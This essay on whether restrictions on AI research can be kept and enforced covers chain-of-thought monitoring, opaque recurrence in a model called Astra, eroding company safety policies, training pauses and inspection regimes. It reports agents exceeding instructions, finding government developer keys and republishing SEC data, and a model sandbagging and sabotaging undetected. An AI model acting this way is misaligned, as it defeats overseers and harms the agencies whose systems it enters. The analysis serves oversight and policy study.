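This kind of increase is also easier with loops than with layers. Adding layers normally requires training a new model, but a developer can sometimes raise the number of loops in a finished one. Researchers trained one academic model with an average of 32 loops and found it could make good use of 64. Other looped models get worse when they run more loops than they did in training, so it's unclear how many loops a frontier developer could add this way.

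Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, objects that looping does not itself hide anything, since a bigger model would have the same effect. This is a good reason not to panic about Astra, which a limit on depth might well have allowed, but it doesn't address the worry about later models.

Some OpenAI staff gave a more radical defence. Joshua Achiam argued that readable reasoning was always going to be too fragile to rely on in the long term, and that any strategy requiring it was doomed. A colleague who posts as roon said that developers must preserve the ability to monitor models, by whatever method, and predicted that within a year monitors based on interpretability would match or beat those that read the chain of thought. Greenblatt doubted this, unless chains of thought had become nearly useless by then.

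Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that developers shouldn't break a useful safeguard now, with nothing to replace it, just because it will eventually fail. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety. He wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he feared a slippery slope to a large number of loops.

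Shavit seems right about the present. A safeguard is worth having even if it works for only two more years, particularly since investigators relied on chains of thought to work out what OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. Achiam's argument is more persuasive as a reason not to make readable text a permanent legal requirement.

### Whether OpenAI broke a restriction

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and published much unflattering evidence about it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text,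 and judged it better behaved overall than the previous model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* contrasted these results with the company's earlier support for readable reasoning.

OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline in monitoring to the model's greater intelligence, not its architecture. According to the LessWrong post, intelligence explains a large part of the decline, but monitoring got worse by more than earlier trends would predict. If OpenAI's researchers are right, a ban on recurrence would have prevented very little of the decline, and design restrictions are unlikely to protect monitoring for long.

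By the 2025 paper's standard, OpenAI did fairly well. It tested the model, published disappointing results and apparently limited a profitable technique. But the public learned about the loops from a leak, and Pachocki promised only to share more about the architecture later. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, European regulators may learn more, because the EU's code of practice turns the reporting that the paper requested into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

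OpenAI broke no promise, since no company had promised to avoid recurrence. Its decision is probably best described as erosion of the informal norm, because it in effect reinterpreted "keep the reasoning readable" to allow loops as long as the depth stayed low. OpenAI would presumably call this compliance, because it gave up some performance to protect monitoring. "Evasion" seems too harsh, since frontier developers keep nearly all their architectures secret and OpenAI disclosed the effect on monitoring, but someone who thought the norm forbade all recurrence might use the word because OpenAI did the work in secret.

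OpenAI researchers responded by asking for a real promise. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper who had since joined the company, hoped frontier developers would commit never to train a frontier model that nobody could monitor. His colleague Jasmine Wang wanted several labs to commit to avoiding neuralese. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the closest thing to such a promise, which is in OpenAI's documentation for Astra. The company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later model exceeds it.

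Other developers have the same temptation. According to 董, researchers at all the major labs were discussing recurrent depth, and Anthropic or Google might well adopt something similar. Two weeks after the leak, OpenAI said it was working with both companies on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they were modeling it on the regulator of American brokers. Such a body could replace the informal norm with a definite limit, if its members agreed on one.

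### The rule against grading a model's reasoning

OpenAI has one fairly clear restriction of its own. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that the company tries not to supervise the chain of thought during training. A model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly so that nobody would feel pressure to make it look nicer. This also made the model harder for rivals to copy, so in that respect keeping the rule helped OpenAI commercially.

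The rule has become harder to keep as OpenAI's models have taken on more complicated work. The models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, which Pachocki says blurs the boundary. The products changed while the rule stayed the same, so the rule has weakened, though not necessarily because anyone intended it to.

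Anthropic broke the same norm by accident. As *Astra is hard to monitor* recounts, the company acknowledged in a risk report that some training had put pressure on the chain of thought. The case resembles the first use of an uncertified plasmid in San Francisco in 1977. In both cases, the organisation knew why the restriction existed, but people broke it because the work was complicated and moved quickly. But Anthropic reported its own mistake, whereas the public heard about the plasmid from a journalist.

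### How the companies rewrote their safety policies

The written safety policies of the three leading American developers are a better test, because the companies stated in them what they would do if a model became too dangerous. All three companies have since changed their policies.

| Company | Early commitment | Later change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training more powerful models if safety measures fell behind | 2026: no general promise to pause alone | Stopping while rivals continued would not make the world safer |
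| OpenAI | 2023: release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and stop developing it if the risk stayed "critical" | 2025: release depends on whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI may relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | A rival's release could change how much risk the world already faces |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put a model on hold or add protections if it reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready | 2025: some safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry | They would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them |

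Anthropic made the strongest promise and later changed it the most. Its 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels, each requiring certain protections, and Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't provide those protections in time. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

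Anthropic's policy also had some effect for a while. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protection, although it had not established that the model needed it. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by some sophisticated insiders. Stem cell scientists similarly dropped their 14-day limit on growing human embryos, but only five years after laboratories became able to reach it.

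In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. Its new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk. The company said that governments had not followed its example as hoped, that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might not be able to meet the highest security requirements. Kaplan added that he didn't think it would help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead.

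Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, so hardly anyone disputes that this was erosion, but people disagree about whether it was justified. Anthropic can fairly reply that leaving in place a promise it expected to break would have been worse than revising it honestly, and that regular risk reports give outsiders information the old policy didn't. But the company knew in 2023 that it had rivals. It made the promise when a pause was a distant possibility and withdrew it when the possibility was closer, because of competition from those rivals, as the pessimists had predicted.

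OpenAI's clause about rivals has more protection against abuse. Before relaxing a safeguard, the company must confirm that the risks have changed, announce what it is doing, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities that could delay a release, and planned to address it through other rules. Google DeepMind's change was milder, partly because its first policy had promised less. Both companies' changes count as erosion, though Google DeepMind also expanded its policy in 2025 to cover new dangers, including a model's ability to manipulate people.

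A developer can be sincere in making a promise that depends on its rivals. In the middle row of Grace's table, holding back is best only if the other player does too. But one developer that drops its safeguard can release all the others from their promises. If each of three developers has a 10% chance in any year of dropping a safeguard for its own reasons, and the other two would then drop theirs, the chance that the safeguard lasts the year is 0.9³, or 73%. With six developers, it is 53%. The 10% figure is invented, but the example shows why such promises get weaker as more companies reach the frontier.

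OpenAI's policy did restrict its work on Astra, the first of its models to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the policy required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use of tools and tested its behaviour before allowing staff to use it widely. It also paused work that didn't meet the new standards until the work complied. These steps followed the revised policy. The 2023 version would have required OpenAI to show before release that safeguards had reduced the risk from critical to medium, which might have taken longer.

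### Promises to governments

Companies have also made promises that they cannot rewrite by themselves. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect them from theft and report their capabilities. None of the commitments ruled out building any particular kind of system.

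In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Scores were lowest on protecting models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The results show that for many commitments the public had no way to tell whether companies had kept them. They don't measure how many promises were broken, because a company with good security could score low by not disclosing it.

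The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were closer to a restriction on research. Sixteen companies, joined later by a few more, agreed to publish safety policies by early 2025 and to define the level of risk they considered intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

METR counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025, so several signatories had missed the deadline. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve policies against the standards of other dangerous industries and gave them scores between 8% and 35%. The scores measured the quality of the policies, not whether companies follow them. Compliance with the central promise, not to build an intolerably risky model, is harder still to score because each company sets its own risk threshold and decides whether it has crossed it.

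Promises to publish are easier to check. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public but did not publish a safety report on it until some weeks later. That August, sixty British politicians accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google had called the early release experimental and maintained that it was keeping its promises. Whether it did depends on whether the commitments cover "experimental" releases. If they do, Google relied on a label to break its commitment for a few weeks, which comes close to open evasion.

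### OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence that a developer will hold back under competitive pressure comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted development of its models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

OpenAI paused again in September. On the 25th it disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, agents found developer keys for access to Education Department data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company announced hours later that it had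 stopped training its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It expected to have to pause again.

Three days after that, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The delay is at least one exception to the prediction, made by the critic of Hubinger's proposal, that companies would lean towards deployment whenever a finished model did badly on a test.

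OpenAI had strong reasons to carry on. The Associated Press's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI had postponed its own until at least the following year while it worked on safety. On 30 November, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had set it back relative to its competitors.

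In the terms used here, the September pause was a moratorium, and by deciding to begin it, OpenAI complied with a restriction it had imposed on itself. The condition for ending the pause was vague, and only OpenAI could decide whether it had been met. The biologists of 1974 at least had an international meeting to wait for, and they didn't have to trust a single laboratory to judge its own work.

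A sceptic could also say that the pause was in OpenAI's interest. Its agents had just embarrassed it in front of the federal government, and its president was about to attend a White House meeting on AI. Another incident that week might have hurt it more than losing a few weeks of training. In the inequality, a public scandal raises *L*, the loss a developer expects if it is caught taking further risks. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will stop after something has visibly gone wrong, but weaker evidence that they would stop because of a danger that has not yet caused harm.

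Outsiders could confirm more about the incidents than about the pause. The two agencies commented publicly on what the agents had done. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website, but OpenAI did not confirm this. Customers could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had not been released, but news reports of the halt in training relied on OpenAI's own statements. A company can also stop its largest training runs while its researchers keep designing the next model and running small experiments. OpenAI and five other companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor with access to OpenAI's computing records could check whether any future pause was real.

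## Can hidden breaches be found? The Soviet weapons programme and checks on AI companies

An auditor can use a company's computing records to check that it is keeping to a pause, but only if the company hands over all of them. A company that was secretly breaking a restriction would leave some out. The worst secret breach in biology was the Soviet weapons programme, which outsiders suspected for about ten years before an insider confirmed it.

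### How the Soviet Union hid its weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but allows protective research, such as work on vaccines. It doesn't provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

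About a year after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons work. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* describes a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, that employed 50,000 people at 52 sites. Some of the sites did make medicines and vaccines, which gave the others a cover story.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. The news came out slowly, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October without giving details, then named Sverdlovsk early in 1980. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring and found evidence of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit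 by the Soviet defence minister, which had not seemed important at the time.

The Soviet government said that people had eaten infected meat. The lie was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the area and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The government didn't let foreigners into the city to check. The CIA showed its evidence to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported the ban on biological weapons, and he was sceptical. American officials had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and scientists including Meselson had found that accusation unsupported. In 1989 he was still telling the Senate that the evidence favoured the Soviet explanation.

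That same year Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected while at a scientific conference abroad. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Pasechnik told interviewers that for a long time he hadn't known his work violated the treaty, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). If that is true, the programme's secrecy kept even an institute director from recognising the breach.

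In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, privately told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were correct, and he said so publicly in May. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. Russia then let Meselson's team into the city. The team worked out where the victims had been and showed that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Meselson published the findings in November 1994, more than 15 years after the outbreak.

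Exposure didn't immediately end the programme. Yeltsin said that after the outbreak the head of the KGB had wanted the Sverdlovsk production site scrapped, but that the laboratories had moved to another region. Yeltsin banned the work by decree in April 1992, but the decree was "not obeyed", according to a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*. Russia agreed that September to let American and British experts visit its sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and the visitors never got into the main military laboratories.

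Even the proof from Sverdlovsk did not settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Meselson calculated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from the protective research the treaty allows. American weapons experts thought the release must have involved pounds of spores. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

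### Why the treaty still has no inspectors

From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to repair the convention. Countries would declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and that inspectors might learn the secrets of drug companies and of America's own biological defence programme. The other countries didn't go ahead without the United States, and a conference that December ended without agreement.

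AI companies could make both arguments today. The argument about cheats is weaker than it sounds, since an inspection can be useful without proving guilt. If the Soviet Union had been required to let inspectors into Sverdlovsk in 1979, it would have had to hide the autopsy evidence or refuse them entry, and refusing would have been suspicious. But the argument about secrets was enough to defeat the protocol even after the largest evasion in the treaty's history was public knowledge.

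### What gives a breach away

Investigators can find a secret programme by looking at its buildings, staff, supplies and results, or by talking to somebody who works there. An AI company differs from Biopreparat in all of these respects.

| Possible evidence | Soviet weapons programme | AI company breaking a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Satellites could see them but not what people did inside | Big data centres are conspicuous, but engineers can change a design in any office |
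| Staff | Tens of thousands, many of whom knew only their own part | Hundreds for a large new model, perhaps a handful for a new training method |
| Supplies | Much of the equipment also had civilian uses | Frontier training needs many specialised chips and a lot of power, but a forbidden design needs nothing unusual |
| Insiders | They couldn't travel freely, and talking was dangerous | They can resign or call a journalist, but may lose their jobs, friends and shares |
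| Results | Stayed secret unless there was an accident | Outsiders can test released models but not those a company keeps for itself |

A very large training run is therefore easier to detect than a weapons laboratory was. A change of architecture or training method is probably harder to detect, because a model with opaque recurrence runs on the same chips in the same buildings as any other model. The public heard about the loops in Astra through a leak, and about the gene-edited twins largely because He Jiankui wanted people to know.

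Testing a released model might raise suspicions, for example if it solved much longer problems than expected without writing anything down. But the company could say that the model was more intelligent, and outsiders would be in Meselson's position, with evidence that fits both a breach and an innocent explanation.

Finding breaches quickly also matters more in AI. The Soviet Union never used its new weapons in a war, so the long delay did less harm than it might have. A developer that secretly broke a restriction could have a better product within months, and the model might be dangerous as soon as it was running, so a check as slow as Western intelligence was in the 1980s would be almost useless.

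### Counting chips and interviewing researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that expects superintelligence built by anything like current methods to kill everyone. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed attempt to deal with both large and small breaches. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

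Enforcing these limits depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The H100 is a standard AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of exactly 16 could stay outside the system, but it would have to run for about a week to reach the monitored range and two years to reach the ban.

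This works better for larger clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a hidden data centre with 10,000 such chips, partly from its power use. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The problem is getting worse, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years, and inspectors might well miss a project that is now easy to find. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, by itself cut the computing power required about sevenfold.

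For this reason Article VIII of the draft restricts research as well as hardware. It covers:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways of spreading training across sites that nobody monitors;
- better AI chips and better ways of making them.

A technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

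The draft's checks on research rely on the small number of people who can do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that a few hundred of these are critical to frontier AI. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview such people, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors examining a training run in the monitored range would also check that it used only approved methods. This could reveal opaque recurrence, which counting chips would not detect.

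A large secret programme would probably be discovered if dozens of well-known researchers disappeared from public life or couldn't explain what they were working on. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers and a new idea might go undetected.

Their plan also works less well against recursive self-improvement. They say it is much easier to tell whether somebody is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. This mattered little in August 2025, because they didn't think existing models could contribute much to such research. By October 2026, on METR's assessment, models were contributing a great deal at Anthropic. An inspector in a data centre today would have to tell whether copies of a model were answering customers' questions or designing its successor.

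A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection under Article X. The accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such inspections a year. However, the executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, this seems to let either country block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked a complaint in the Security Council, though other countries could learn something from the refusal. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no country requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years. Governments may be reluctant to accuse another country so publicly, even when they have the right to.

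The proposed agreement would have large drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up useful AI, end the American lead, burden industry and risk exposing sensitive information. They also call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", and admit that governments could abuse the power to track scientists. They think the danger of superintelligence justifies these drawbacks. Someone who puts that danger at one in a thousand, rather than the one in ten they use as an example, would have good reason to disagree.

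### Evaluators with badges and laptops

One part of this scheme already exists in a milder, voluntary form. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic. They are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. ABC News reported that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

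The main reason to put evaluators inside a company is that problems can begin long before a finished model exists to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for deception and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from the idea, but the argument is sound. Restrictions on design have the same problem, because the breach happens when engineers choose an architecture, months before release.

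Anthropic has moved fairly quickly. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. The company acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put the team at six people.

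METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. One of these is model architectures, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

So if Anthropic promised not to use opaque recurrence and then used it, METR would have a good chance of finding out. METR could presumably tell the public that the company had broken a commitment, but it might not be able to describe the design, in which case readers would have to trust its judgement that the design counted as a breach. This would still be much better than waiting for a leak. If the restriction were precise, such as a limit on opaque serial depth, METR might need to publish only the measured depth.

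Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has too few staff, and by its own account some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a building with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would often have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

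Gyges is right that this isn't regulation. A company planning a serious breach could keep the six evaluators away from it or send them home. But sending them home would be public, and hiding a project from them would require many employees to lie to people in the same office. The arrangement is therefore more useful against carelessness and gradual rule-bending than against a deliberate conspiracy. So far, AI developers' known lapses have looked like carelessness and rule-bending. In November, Amodei proposed that the law should require embedded evaluators, which would address the complaint that Anthropic can revoke their access.

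OpenAI, which promised to follow Anthropic's example, had already brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but one investigation after an accident is much less than permanent access. The auditors that six companies are due to hire may or may not get as much access as METR has at Anthropic.

### Letting everyone see the research

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for total research transparency between the United States and China, goes much further. The public would also see nearly all the research, but customers' data and model weights would stay secure, even from most researchers.

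Cotra, who works at METR, likes this idea because of her experience with the alternative. For a report on the risks of AI in May 2026, METR sent questionnaires to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to show that every question was directly relevant to the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes. It couldn't make an open-ended request, such as asking a company to describe its training in detail, so it had little chance of finding problems it hadn't already thought of. Lawyers and publicists went over the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them.

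One question was whether the companies used architectures that let a model think in neuralese, and all four said they didn't. Less than four months later, the report about Astra's loops appeared. OpenAI's answer may well have been true, since Astra might not yet have been relevant and a few extra loops may not count as neuralese. But a reader of METR's report couldn't have known that the answer was open to dispute.

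If outsiders could see the research, they wouldn't have to ask the right question. Cotra thinks checking for a breach would become almost trivial, and that researchers at rival companies would do much of it, because they know what to look for and would enjoy catching a competitor. Rules could also be vaguer, since many experts could object to work that broke the spirit of a rule before anyone had settled its exact wording.

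Cotra admits that, besides exposing trade secrets, total transparency would lose the United States much of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for something more limited that relies on outside auditors. Total transparency also raises a safety objection, which Anthropic gave as its reason for removing evidence from METR's October assessment. Inspectors most need to see methods that make training cheaper, but everyone would copy those methods. Total transparency could therefore speed up AI development unless governments also firmly limited how companies used what they learned.

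The shared system would also show only the research that a country put into it. According to Yeltsin, the Soviet weapons laboratories moved elsewhere after Sverdlovsk. A government that wanted to cheat on Plan A could leave its known companies open to everyone and start a second project in a military facility, so other countries would still need to count chips and track scientists.

### Employees who talk

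Every method described so far works better if an insider is willing to help. Suppose *n* people know about a breach, and each has a chance *r* of telling outsiders in a given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that the breach stays secret for the year is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If 500 people know and *r* is 1%, that chance is below 1%. If *r* is 0.1% instead, it rises to 61%. If 20 people know and *r* is 1%, it is 82%.

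These figures are invented, but the Soviet record shows how small *r* can be. If Biopreparat had about 50,000 staff for 16 years, its first defector appeared after roughly 800,000 person-years of work. Many of those people didn't know what they were working on, and those who did had good reason to fear the KGB. Employees of AI companies are much freer to talk, so a company would find it hard to train a large forbidden model in secret. But twenty people could probably keep quiet about a forbidden training method for a while, particularly if talking would end their careers.

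That is why the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers matters beyond the people involved. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were lead authors of the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought, and Jasmine Wang had called for companies to promise to avoid neuralese. On 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired all three after an internal investigation, and that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

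ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said on 9 October that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details and said it needed a high degree of trust to do its work.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the company's statements about the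 dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right, and both could be partly true. A researcher trying to improve safety may break a real confidentiality rule, because an outside evaluator often needs information that a rival would also want. But *r* will fall if other employees think that talking to an evaluator is risky, whether or not it is.

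The law gives whistleblowers some protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the Act. The Act requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, so a large developer that broke a restriction in its policy would violate the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. Scher and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

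These legal protections have large gaps, however. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who built a forbidden architecture might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken the law, and breaking an informal promise between companies usually isn't illegal. MIRI's draft would protect many more people, including suppliers and relatives as well as staff. It would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting, and offer asylum to those who had to flee.

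SB 53 protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. An evaluator such as METR isn't on the list, so an employee who told METR about a breach would probably have to rely on the company's own rules for protection. Anthropic's rules now encourage staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

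## Can law reach those who never agreed?

Finding a breach achieves little if nobody can punish it. Unlike a company's promise, a law can bind people who reject it. But the government needs a way to put pressure on them, such as through their money, their customers or the equipment they need. Biologists have got round restrictions by working abroad and by finding a different funder.

### A breach abroad

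In 1980, the Californian doctor Martin Cline tried gene therapy on two young women, in Israel and Italy, without his university's approval. Both had beta-thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. He took out some of their bone marrow, exposed the cells to DNA that included a working copy of the faulty gene, and put the cells back. He had told the Israeli hospital that he wouldn't use recombinant DNA, but he did. The treatment doesn't seem to have helped or harmed either patient.

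American officials had no authority over hospitals in Jerusalem and Naples, but they could penalize Cline because his laboratory in the United States depended on federal grants. He lost grants, and for the next three years a report of the investigation went with every application he made.

This punishment was mild. Cline kept his professorship and nobody prosecuted him, whereas He Jiankui went to prison. It also worked only because Cline wanted more federal money. A doctor with a private clinic and rich patients could have done the same experiment without losing anything the NIH controlled.

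Like that private doctor, frontier developers don't need grants, but they would find it harder to escape the law by moving abroad. An American company that trains its models in a data centre in the Gulf is still an American company, and if there is a law to enforce, a court at home can fine it or give orders to its executives. To escape, it would have to move its headquarters and many of its staff, and probably find other investors. Legislators can also write laws that cover what people do abroad. Germany's 2002 stem cell law exposed German scientists to prosecution for joining some foreign projects, until parliament amended it in 2008 to cover only work done in Germany.

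### Research that found another funder

Since January 1996, Congress has barred the health department from paying for research that destroys human embryos or creates them for study. It renews this ban, the Dickey–Wicker amendment, in the department's budget every year. The ban doesn't make the research illegal. In 1998, James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin became the first person to grow stem cells from human embryos, with funding from the biotechnology company Geron. He worked in a separate laboratory to keep federally funded equipment out of the project.

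In January 1999, government lawyers got round the ban by deciding that stem cells were not embryos. Federal money could then pay for experiments on the cells, as long as other money had paid for destroying the embryos. President Bush's 2001 policy limited the funding to cell lines that already existed, and only about 20 of those turned out to be usable. Biologists at Harvard responded by making 17 new lines with private money and sharing them with other scientists. Some laboratories bought duplicate equipment and labelled it so that nobody would use federally funded equipment on the wrong cells.

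California's 2004 measure was much larger. Its $3 billion came to about $300 million a year over ten years, when the NIH was spending roughly $24 million a year on human embryonic stem cell research. The state's money also covered other kinds of stem cells, and lawsuits delayed the bonds until 2007. Voters approved another $5.5 billion in 2020.

The federal funding ban delayed scientists and made their work harder, but it mostly changed who paid for the research. Many of its supporters may have wanted no more than that, since they objected to taxpayers funding the work. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research also left privately funded work unrestricted. A restriction meant to prevent a dangerous result has to cover privately funded work too.

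Frontier developers have private money, so a government can't restrict them much through conditions on grants. It could instead refuse to buy their products, but those sales are small compared with their revenue. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, while OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion. Another government could also pay developers to do what their own country discourages, much as California paid for stem cell research that the federal government would not fund.

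### What current law forbids

Governments can still regulate companies they don't fund, and Europe and two American states now do. None of their laws forbids companies from building a particular architecture or reaching a particular level of capability.

| Law | Main requirement | Largest fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Don't sell or use AI for certain purposes | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | In force since February 2025 |
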